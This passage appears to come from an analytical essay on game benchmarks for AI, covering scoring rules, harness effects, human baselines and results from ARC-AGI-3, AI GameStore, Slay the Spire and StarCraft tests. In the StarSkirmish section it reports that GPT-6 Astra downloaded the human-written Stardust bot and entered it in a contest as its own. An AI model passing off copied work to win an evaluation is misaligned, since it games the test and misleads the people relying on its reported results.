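A score of 100 therefore matches the median person. "Clip" means any result below 1 becomes 1 and any above 10,000 becomes 10,000. Ying and colleagues then take the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, because scores can be heavily skewed. If a model matched the median person on 99 games and scored 10,000 on the last, its ordinary average would be 199, but its geometric mean only about 105.

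The lower limit has a large effect on the geometric mean. Without it, a single zero would make the mean zero. Suppose a model scores 50 on seven games and zero on three. Its ordinary average is 35, and its geometric mean, with the zeros raised to the lower limit of 1, is 50^0.7 ≈ 15.5. The same scores would give a geometric mean of about 7.7 if the limit were 0.1, and about 31 if it were 10.

The models scored below 1% of the human median on 30–40% of the games. GPT-5.2 scored 8.3 overall. If 35 of its 100 game scores were at the lower limit, its geometric mean on the other 65 would be about 26. Its overall score of about 8% of human performance therefore combines near-total failure on some games with moderate results on the rest.

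The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores efficiency instead of points. Its games are turn-based puzzles without instructions, and each has a series of levels. For each level that a system completes, the score compares h, the number of actions in the human baseline, with a, the number the system took:

Level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. The ratio is squared to penalize trying things at random. The limit of 1.15 stops a system from earning a huge score by finding a shortcut. As written, the formula allows a maximum of 1.15² ≈ 132%, but the accompanying text says 115%.

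Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A system that completes only the first three levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each, scores 25% on each of those levels. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) × 25%/15 = 10%, although it has completed three-fifths of the levels. A cap also limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, which is 40% here, however efficiently the system played them. The final score is the average over all games.

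To save money, official runs stop a system once it has taken five times the human median number of actions on a level. A completed level will therefore rarely score much below (1/5)² = 4%, and solutions that need more actions count as failures. Reasoning steps and tool calls do not affect the score unless they change the game, so a system could think for hours before an efficient move. The foundation's leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately.

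### What the harness changes

The harness affects which abilities a game tests. Hu, Huo and colleagues found in *Lmgame Bench* that language models often misread even simple game boards from screenshots, so they wrote software that turns the picture into text, such as a list of each object's position. They also gave models a record of earlier turns and prompted them to reflect on their mistakes. The full harness improved scores in all of their games. But when a model receives the board as text, its score no longer measures whether it can read the screen.

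Hu and colleagues' harness pauses *Super Mario Bros.* while the model computes its next action, which removes the time pressure. But the model must then set in advance how many frames a jump should last, and it receives only one image after the action ends. If Mario is still in the air, the model cannot determine how high he has jumped.

AI GameStore pauses the game once per second of play. The model receives recent screenshots and its own notes, then chooses key presses for the next five intervals of 0.2 seconds. After 120 requests it has played for two minutes, the same as a human participant, but has taken 12 to 18 times as long in real time. The leading models did about as badly on games that needed little timing or coordination, which suggests that other weaknesses contribute more to their low scores than slow reactions do.

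Tools can affect scores even more than pausing does. Ying and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on their ten public games inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model work as an agent. It scored 12.5, compared with 5.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the standard harness, though some of that difference may come from the newer model. The comparison in *ARC-AGI-3* is cleaner because it uses the same model. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, which let it write code to search its record of past actions. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

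The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that scores achieved with special harnesses reflect the ingenuity of the harnesses' designers, so its official leaderboard gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation accepts that the 97.1% is also evidence that the model could read the board and send valid moves all along. A score of zero without a harness shows what the model does without help, but a business choosing an AI system may care more about what it can do with help. Performance with and without help is also hard to separate, because developers can run tools behind the interface that testers use, and *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the models' own systems.

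Rules for handling errors have a similar effect. Unlike Lunt's experiment, Game Arena's chess harness doesn't give models a list of legal moves. It also doesn't explain why a move is illegal, and a model that fails to make a legal move four times in a row loses the game. In poker, the harness checks or folds for the model after a second illegal action, so the model loses at most that hand. Chess therefore penalizes repeated illegal moves much more heavily than poker does. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* separately estimates how often a model avoids timeouts and repeated illegal moves, and how often it wins matches that finish properly, using about 38,000 matches in 30 games.

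The wording of the prompt can also affect a model's score. Game Arena consulted professional poker players on its prompt, which tells models to maximise their expected winnings and to stay near equilibrium unless they can exploit an opponent. Without these instructions, a model might reasonably play safe to protect its chips, and its score would partly reflect that goal.

### Which humans, and under what conditions

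A human baseline also depends on how researchers recruit and treat the players. Ying and colleagues hired 106 people through Prolific, an online recruitment service. Each person played ten randomly assigned games once, for two minutes each, so the median for each game comes from only roughly 11 newcomers.

The ARC Prize Foundation brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115–140 plus $5 for each game they solved. After 20 minutes on a game, staff asked players to finish, and at 30 minutes they stopped them. Players could not play the same game twice, but they could restart a level. Some restarted after finding the solution to finish in fewer actions. Others rushed through many games and abandoned the hard ones, apparently because they misunderstood the bonus. The foundation excluded their sessions.

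The two projects also define the baseline differently. AI GameStore uses the median of everyone's scores. *ARC-AGI-3* had ten people try each game and kept the game if at least two of them completed it. For each level, it ranks only the people who completed that level and uses the middle one as the baseline. A typical newcomer would therefore score about 100 on an AI GameStore game but could fall well short of 100% on *ARC-AGI-3*.

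A baseline set by practiced players would lower scores further. A system that takes 40 actions on a level scores 25% against a newcomers' baseline of 20 actions. A player who already knew the rules might need only 10, and against that baseline the system would score about 6%.

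## Games with known rules

Chess, poker, Stratego and StarCraft all have published rules, and people have discussed how to play them for decades. Special-purpose systems now beat the best human players at many such games. General-purpose models can attempt any of them but usually play worse. A special-purpose system's win is mostly evidence about one skill and one training method, while a general-purpose model's result may also be evidence about versatility.

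### How AlphaZero learned

In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave AlphaZero the rules of the three board games but no human games or advice on strategy. For any position, its neural network produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first these are random guesses. Training then repeats four steps.

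1. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play. At every point in a line, it follows the move with the highest value of

   Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate from earlier lines that used the move, P is the probability the network gave the move, N is the number of lines that have passed through the position so far, n is the number of those lines that used the move, and c is a constant. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the result from there, and the program uses that estimate to update Q for every move in the line. After the search, the program makes a real move, favouring the moves that appeared in the most lines, and continues until the game ends. The network then adjusts its estimates towards the actual result, and its move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured.

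Suppose 100 lines have passed through a position and c is 1. Move A appeared in 80 of them with an average estimate of 0.10, and the network gave it a probability of 0.5. Its total is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81 ≈ 0.16. Move B appeared in 19 lines with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.05 + 0.3 × 10/20 = 0.20. The program tries B in the next line, even though A has the higher average estimate, because it has examined B much less.

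The search finds better moves than the network's first guesses. The network improves by imitating the search, so the next search starts from better guesses.

For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Because most games were draws, its 57% score amounts to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Critics of an earlier 100-game match had objected that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed minute per move. The longer match gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds per move.

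AlphaZero is good evidence for the claim about training methods because the same procedure mastered three games, though it trained a separate network for each. All three games have two players, no chance and no hidden information, and AlphaZero could simulate each of them perfectly.

### Hidden pieces in Stratego

A Stratego player sees where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are, so a program cannot search from the true position as AlphaZero does. Google DeepMind (2022) judged that this kind of search would not scale to Stratego and built DeepNash without it. Perolat and colleagues reported that DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games against expert players on an online site and reached the site's all-time top three. But in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) judged earlier Stratego programs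 weaker than top human players.

Their own program, Ataraxos, brought search back. It first learned a strategy from its 163 million games of self-play. A reader's notes on *Superhuman AI for Stratego* outline what it does before each move:

1. A second network studies the game so far and estimates what each hidden piece might be. A piece that has never moved, for example, is more likely to be a bomb, because bombs cannot move.
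2. The program fills in the hidden pieces according to these estimates.
3. It plays the game forward for a limited number of turns, using its trained strategy for both sides, and estimates who is winning.
4. It averages these estimates to get a value for each possible move.
5. It shifts its strategy towards the moves with higher values, with a penalty for straying too far from what it learned in training.

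The penalty helps keep the program unpredictable, which good play in Stratego requires. In a simplified version of the last step, the program multiplies each move's old probability by e^(ηQ), where Q is the move's estimated value and η controls the size of the shift, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose two moves each have an old probability of 50%, their estimated chances of winning (Q) are 0.6 and 0.5, and η is 5. The better move becomes e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely as the other, so the new probabilities are 62% and 38%.

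Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, according to Sokota and colleagues, whereas some earlier game-playing projects spent millions. Ataraxos scored 17 out of 20 points (85%) against Pim Niemeijer. With a 95% margin of error of about ±12 percentage points, even this short match is strong evidence that Ataraxos was the better player. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that Ataraxos used a fixed strategy throughout. Niemeijer knew this and could look for weaknesses from game to game, which another former world champion considered a large handicap for the program.

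*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* had described Fog of War chess as the turn-based game with the most hidden information at which a program was superhuman. Ataraxos also broke that record with Stratego, which has far more hidden information.

Ataraxos's result in Stratego shows a specific skill and strengthens the claim about training methods, since search and self-play now work with a great deal of hidden information. The Generals.io program by Straka and colleagues supports the same claim. It omitted several complications of earlier systems, including imitation of human players, and still reached first place on a leaderboard of more than 5,000 people. MIT News' *With most information hidden, the game Stratego had stumped AI* suggests that Ataraxos could one day help people make real decisions that involve hidden information, but few such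 decisions have the reliable simulator that self-play needs.

### Famous wins and their restrictions

Several earlier victories happened under conditions that limit what can be concluded from them. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, but Kasparov had none of Deep Blue's recent games to study beforehand, and IBM retired the machine without a rematch.

Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands against professionals in 2019. Because the match lasted only 10,000 hands, the 95% margin of error was about ±4.9 big blinds per 100 hands, even after a correction for luck. Every player started each hand with the same number of chips, so the match did not test play with unusually large or small stacks.

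DeepMind revealed in January 2019 that AlphaStar, its program for the war game StarCraft II, had beaten two professionals 10–0. Critics objected that it could see the whole map without moving a camera and act in bursts too fast for a person. A later version with a camera and stricter speed limits ranked above 99.8% of active players but below the world's best.

OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in 2019. The match rules limited both teams to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

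The wins are real, but these restrictions narrow the skill that each win demonstrates. OpenAI Five was better than the champions at a smaller version of Dota 2 that the champions had practised less than the full game.

### Negotiation or tactics in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game, set before the First World War, in which seven players fight for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players don't have to keep their promises, so the game seems to test persuasion and trust as well as tactics.

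Cicero, a system Meta built specifically to play Diplomacy, combined a language model with a planning program. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, then chose Cicero's moves. The language model wrote messages to fit those plans, and filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would harm Cicero's position. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played anonymously in 40 online games against 82 people. It took 25.8% of the points on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

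A good score in Diplomacy could come from persuading people or from moving armies well. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen further games, with more than 200 hours of human play, and analysed the messages as well as the moves. They found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deception and persuasion, and concluded that it relied mainly on strategy. The original games also allowed only five minutes per round of negotiation, which gave human players little time to build relationships.

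Cicero's result is therefore strong evidence of skill at Diplomacy but much weaker evidence of skill at negotiating. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech et al., 2025) introduces a harness that lets general-purpose language models play the full game, including messages, without special training.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a free Go program, trained with methods similar to AlphaZero's, that plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's network stayed fixed while the attacker played it repeatedly and learned which positions led KataGo to make mistakes. The attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

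The attacker did this even though it was weak enough at Go for ordinary amateurs to beat it. Its main trick is to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

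Defending against it was difficult. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new one. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

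A weakness that appeared in only one of every 10,000 ordinary games would hardly affect a program's rating, and self-play would produce few examples to learn from. But an opponent who could create the situation on purpose might win nearly every time. Reliability depends on how a program performs in the worst situations, including those an opponent engineers, and a rating measures only average strength. Evidence of superhuman skill at Go is therefore a much better reason to trust KataGo's advice in a typical game than to rely on the program against someone who wants it to fail.

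Niemeijer's failure to find a winning trick against Ataraxos in their Stratego match is weak evidence that there isn't one. He could look for flaws, but he had only 20 games, far fewer than the program that found KataGo's weakness.

### General-purpose models in Game Arena

Kaggle Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament for language models, in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, 4–0. The Arena added Werewolf and two-player no-limit hold'em in February 2026, as Kelly announced. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings at the time, according to The Decoder. Those rankings predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so they do not show how the strongest current models play.

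Chess, poker and Werewolf have little in common, and no special-purpose system plays all three. If one model does well at all of them, that is some evidence of versatility, which a win at chess alone would not be. However, a model can rank first among language models at a game while playing it far worse than a special-purpose program.

Google plans to add Go and video games. More games would help most if they included some that people have written little advice about, since a model that did well only at famous games might be relying on text about each one in its training data.

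### Slay the Spire

*Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower of battles. The player must choose cards that will still be useful many battles later, and one bad fight can end the attempt, or "run". Researchers have tested both special-purpose systems and general-purpose models on the original game and its 2026 sequel, which allows an unusually direct comparison between the two kinds of AI. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Simon Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, the benchmark that the research group Epoch AI uses to test models on the game. In SpireClimb, a model has to play by reading the screen and clicking, as a person would.

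In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the base difficulty. In the table below, the results for general-purpose models and the estimates for top human players come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The other rows come from the developers of special-purpose systems.

| Player | Type | Game and difficulty | Runs won |
|---|---|---|---|
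| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | Original, base | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | Original, hardest | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General-purpose | Original, hardest | 20% |
| Amber Eye | Special-purpose | Original, hardest, one character | 90% |
| Top human players | Human | Original, hardest | About 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | Sequel, hardest | 35% |
| Chen and Xie's agents | Special-purpose | Sequel, hardest | 8% |
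| AlphaDefect | Special-purpose | Sequel, hardest | 62–80% |
| Top human players | Human | Sequel, hardest | About 95% |

*Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, is further evidence for AlphaZero's training method. It describes a hobby project that applied the method to a game with chance and hidden cards, which AlphaZero's three board games lacked. Training took a month on a home computer and about 13.8 million games. The program won 90 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% range of roughly 83% to 94%, so the result is compatible with the estimate for top human players.

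Training an AI specifically for a game does not guarantee a better result. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) trained agents that won 80% of runs at the game's lowest difficulty but only 8% at the highest. GPT-6 Astra, which had no training designed for the game, did much better on the same version.

*AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and Komiyama, 2026) shows how much a system's performance can depend on the information it receives. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network for each of six characters on between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions. Because the game is single-player, the networks learned from repeated runs rather than self-play. They receive the identities of the cards and enemies present, along with consequences calculated by the game's software, such as the damage each card would do. When Chen and colleagues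 removed the identities of the cards, enemies and other items, the network won no runs. Removing the calculated consequences lowered its win rate by 8.3 percentage points.

GPT-6 Astra has to get this information from the screen. Its lower score may reflect worse strategy, trouble with reading and clicking, or both. AlphaDefect's higher score shows that a network can learn excellent strategy for this game, but not that it could operate a computer.

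How strong an AI appears also depends heavily on which human players it is compared with. Chen and colleagues compare AlphaDefect with runs that players of all levels uploaded to a website. These players won 11–20% of their runs, depending on the character. GPT-6 Astra's 35% win rate is well above that range but far below the 95% for top players.

These results directly support claims about skill at a long card game. Mantell and Stewart suggest that a model good at SpireClimb may also be better prepared for computer work. Chen and colleagues compare the game with logistics and clinical treatment planning, where one person also makes hundreds of linked decisions under uncertainty. Both comparisons rely on premise 3.

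### Writing StarCraft programs and playing StarCraft

Two recent benchmarks use *StarCraft: Brood War*, the predecessor of the game AlphaStar played, but they test different abilities. In StarSkirmish, a language model has one hour to write a program, or "bot", that plays the game. The model can run practice games and revise its code. In Brood War Bench, the model itself gives the orders while the game runs.

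In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), nine models wrote five bots each. Every bot played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents: ten competitive human-written bots and three simple demonstration bots. GPT-6 Astra came first, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were practically tied, with average win rates between 37% and 39%.

Those averages include games against the three demonstration bots. If a model's bots won all of those games, an overall win rate of 38% would mean they won only about 19% against the competitive opponents. Against the three strongest human-written bots, GPT-6 Astra's bots won 7% of games, or about 19 of 270. People spent far more than an hour writing those bots, so the comparison shows that current models cannot match years of expert work in an hour. It is weaker evidence of what they could do with more time.

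The harness may have affected the ranking too. In September, McPheeters (2026) ran every model in *StarSkirmish Bench* with the same neutral harness, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first place. In October, each model ran in its own developer's coding software with more reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra moved clearly ahead. McPheeters also changed the opponents and the scoring, so we can't tell how much of the shift the harness caused.

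The models that practised most against strong opponents tended to do best. This fits the claim that StarSkirmish measures the ability to learn from experiments, though models that program better may simply be ready for strong opponents sooner. Scores correlated only weakly (0.26) with a widely used general index of AI ability. With nine models, the correlation would need to be about 0.7 to make chance an unlikely explanation, so this result is not enough to tell whether StarSkirmish and the index measure different things.

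In a related live contest, GPT-6 Astra tried to use a human-written bot, Lane (2026) reported in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) identified the bot as Stardust, one of the strongest available, and wrote that GPT-6 Astra had downloaded its code and entered it in the contest. McPheeters, who runs the contest, removed the copied code before letting the model continue. Wins with Stardust's code would have shown that GPT-6 Astra could find a good bot, but not that it could write one. The October benchmark gave models no internet access, so they could not download a bot.

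Playing the game directly is harder still for language models. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* ran 171 matches among models at various levels of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting won all 18 of its games, but Swerdlow judged that no model played above beginner level and that a human beginner would have beaten them all with one simple early attack.

Speed was part of the problem. That version of GPT-6 Astra made about 13 actions a minute, while AlphaStar's stricter limits allowed 22 in five seconds. Some models thought for so long that their opponents destroyed them while they were thinking. In one 43-minute game, Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands and never built a fighting unit. Models also divided the work among assistants that rarely communicated, so one assistant sent soldiers to attack one at a time while others were planning a larger army.

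StarSkirmish is evidence of one specific skill, writing and improving programs under time pressure. Brood War Bench is evidence that current models have not yet turned their knowledge of StarCraft into competent real-time play.

### Strategy guides and game records

A language model tested on a famous game has probably been trained not only on its rules but also on strategy guides, forum discussions and records of expert games. This contamination can raise the model's score by letting it recall exactly what to do in a familiar position, such as a standard chess opening, or apply general advice to a position it has never seen.

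Human experts read guides too, so a model that wins with the help of guides can still play the game. That help mainly undermines the claim that the model can learn unfamiliar tasks.

*Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, an amateur test, illustrates how familiarity with a game might affect a model's play. An Anthropic model first played a new character that uses an effect called doom, which kills an enemy only after the enemy has attacked. The model often planned as if doom worked sooner, and it never recorded the discrepancy in its notes or tried an experiment to resolve it. The tester then switched to a character from the original game, with simpler abilities that players had discussed online for years. Comparing the two characters' results would not isolate the effect of contamination, since the older character is also easier to understand.

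Epoch AI ran a similar check with the sequel, which models have read less about. GPT-6 Astra won more often at the sequel's hardest setting than at the original's, but the sequel's is also easier. Comparing the odds of winning roughly adjusts for this. Top human players' odds rise from 85:15 in the original to 95:5 in the sequel, a factor of about 3.4, while GPT-6 Astra's rise from 17:83 to 35:65, a factor of about 2.6. The model gained slightly less than people did, as one would expect if familiarity had helped it with the original. But if top players actually win 93% of runs in the sequel rather than 95%, their odds rise by a factor of only 2.3 and the conclusion reverses. The check makes it unlikely that memory alone explains the scores, but it doesn't show how much memory contributes.

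A model can also know good advice and fail to follow it. *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987, has extensive guides and public source code, yet language models struggled with it for years. In *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), Kenny reported that GPT-6 Astra completed the game in September 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. The model wrote its own harness and could consult the source code. Kenny had watched earlier models fail in January, although they could explain the game's dangers. Better access to information may account for some of the improvement, but a player still has to recognise, over tens of thousands of turns, which advice applies.

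A model without internet access can still use what it learned about a game in training. Stardust's code, for example, has been public for years, so a model may have seen it. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing obscure games, as Epoch AI did with the card game *Earthborne Rangers*. Less advice has been published about such games, so a model has to work out more of the strategy itself.

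## Unfamiliar games with unstated rules

A company that can obtain a game, even an obscure one, can train a model on it. Researchers can prevent this with a held-out game, which they keep from developers. Suppose two systems both finish a puzzle game in 50 moves, one after a million practice games and the other on its first attempt. They get the same score, but only the second has shown that it can learn the game quickly, because the first may have done well only through practice.

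Keeping a game secret is different from leaving its rules unstated. A player who gets a full rulebook with a new board game only has to find a good strategy. Without a rulebook, the player also has to work out the rules and may not even know what counts as winning.

### From new rulebooks to no rulebooks

Research on general game playing began with the easier case, in which a program must play any game whose rules it is given. Plaat cites Metagamer, an early program from 1992 that could play a range of chess-like games from a formal description of their rules. Stanford University's Logic Group later started tournaments in which a single program has to play whatever games come up. The programs work out from each game's description how to represent the board and the moves. AlphaZero needed people to design these representations, so Plaat considers it less general in this respect.

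*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) proposed measuring general intelligence with a broad sample of games. *General Video Game Playing* (Levine, Congdon and colleagues) extended general game playing to video games, and a competition followed. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) adapted games from that tradition for language models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted all 118 games and failed most of the levels, although the levels were fairly small and simple for people.

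In 2025 Ying and colleagues proposed testing how quickly a system builds a "world model" of a new game, which is an understanding of how the game works that lets the system predict what an action will do. Such a test needs a steady supply of new games, because each one stops being new once developers have seen it. *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025) uses a language model to invent them. Ying and colleagues object that games produced entirely by machine may lack meaningful structure or have little to do with anything people care about. Their collection, AI GameStore, starts from games that people already enjoy.

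### How AI GameStore rebuilt 100 popular games

Ying and colleagues took the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, a total of 7,500 chart entries, and added 500 independent games from Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to narrow these to 100 games that suited short, scored sessions and did not need specialised knowledge the way poker does.

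Copyright and technical differences made the originals hard to use, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description. Automatic tests caught bugs, and then one of the researchers played the game and told the model what to fix, over an average of 4.7 rounds. The process took about half an hour per game. To check the results, 25 people played remakes and watched clips of the originals. They rated the similarity of the rules and controls at 86 out of 100, compared with 17 for clips of unrelated games.

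In the main experiment, the 106 human players had 120 seconds per game. Seven models got the same playing time, with three runs per game, in the harness that paused every second. In the headline result, the best model scored 8.5% of the human median, slightly above the figure given earlier for GPT-5.2. The differences among the top six models were not statistically significant.

GPT-5.2 sometimes seemed unable to learn from its mistakes. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids, it kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the game does not allow. People made the same error at first but soon stopped. In a remake of *Angry Birds*, where the player launches birds at targets, the model often ignored gravity or fired away from the targets.

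AI GameStore is weaker evidence about unstated rules than about learning to play in general. The harness gave the models a description of each game, and three raters scored how much each game required players to discover hidden rules, with an average of only 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 5. Models scored 4.2% of the human median on games where this was the main demand, but there were only three. The remakes had new levels, but a model that had read about *Angry Birds* would already know roughly how its remake worked.

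The results are also from an older generation of models. The only newer model Ying and colleagues report is Claude Opus 4.6, in the ten-game test with Claude Code described earlier. They found that the seven original models' scores closely followed a general index of AI ability, with a rank correlation of 0.94. If this still holds, the best models of late 2026 should score well above 8.5%, but that prediction is a guess based on seven models.

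### What an ARC-AGI-3 player sees

ARC-AGI-3 has no descriptions or instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell.

The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and creatures that pursue goals. Each game's first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Except for some first levels, the designers wanted random play to solve each level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

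The collection has 135 games. The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 as a demonstration, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and reserves another 55 for its competition. The 110 unpublished games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. Lukas Donkers, one of the developers, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the foundation keeps these games secret because the benchmark tests a player's first attempt, and AI laboratories could train on the games if they leaked.

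The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on its rule that at least two of the ten people who tried a game had to complete it. If only one person in ten could solve a game, the chance of two or more out of ten solving it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. Some very hard games could therefore have passed, although six or more people solved many of the games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

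### Why early models scored below 1%

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A system that completes only the first of a game's five levels, as efficiently as the human baseline, earns 1/15 of that game's points, or 6.7%. It would score 0.5% overall if it did this in one in every 13 games and scored zero in the rest.

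The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examines 160 recordings of play and reasoning. In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it. Early in one game, Claude Opus 4.7 found that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should aim the container and then pour to copy a target picture.

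Models also mistook new games for famous ones, such as *Tetris* or *Breakout*, and wasted moves testing rules from the wrong game. Passing a level could also reinforce a wrong theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while acting on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be finished despite the error, but the model kept a version of the theory on the next level and got stuck.

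These examples show why a model's explanation of a game is useful evidence alongside its score. The foundation analysed the recordings with AI coding tools and had people check the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the standard test, so its explanations came from separate runs in which it was prompted to describe its thinking.

### Two harnesses and two scores

Scores rose quickly in the summer. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness greatly underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had been puzzled that a model that could solve open math problems did so badly at puzzle games.

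The dispute was about memory. A model may produce a long stretch of hidden reasoning before each visible reply. The foundation's standard harness passes on only the notes that the model writes in its replies, so the model loses the rest of its reasoning after every turn. OpenAI's two settings kept the hidden reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working from it. In one public game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

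François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. He told The Decoder that a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, was still not allowed. He considered general settings fair if the company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for the benchmark. He acknowledged that companies might then use different settings, but thought this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

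By September the foundation was reporting both kinds of result. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores on the semi-private games of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction. The two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, so the full results allow a fairer comparison.

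| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The provider adapter added 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Extra thinking made a large difference only when the model had to keep starting again from its notes. Oddly, the model did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, possibly because, without hidden reasoning, it did more of its thinking in the visible replies, which the harness kept.

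The run at maximum effort was also cheaper with the adapter, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 in the standard harness. In cases that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% less text with the adapter.

The foundation argues that each harness has a legitimate use. The standard harness compares different companies' models under the same minimal conditions and tests whether a model can decide for itself what is worth writing down. The provider adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

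The 99.9% score seems more informative about whether GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar puzzles, because the adapter gave no advice about the games and human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. The standard score is better for judging whether one company's model is stronger than another's.

### Learning with fewer actions than people

The foundation also found that GPT-6 Astra, with the provider adapter at maximum effort, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had wrongly predicted that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

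The model appears to have done this by keeping notes in a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its planned steps. In a separate test with coding tools, it wrote programs to search a maze, model the movements of guards and check its predictions against what happened. The foundation attributes that result to the model and its tools together, since human testers had no such help.

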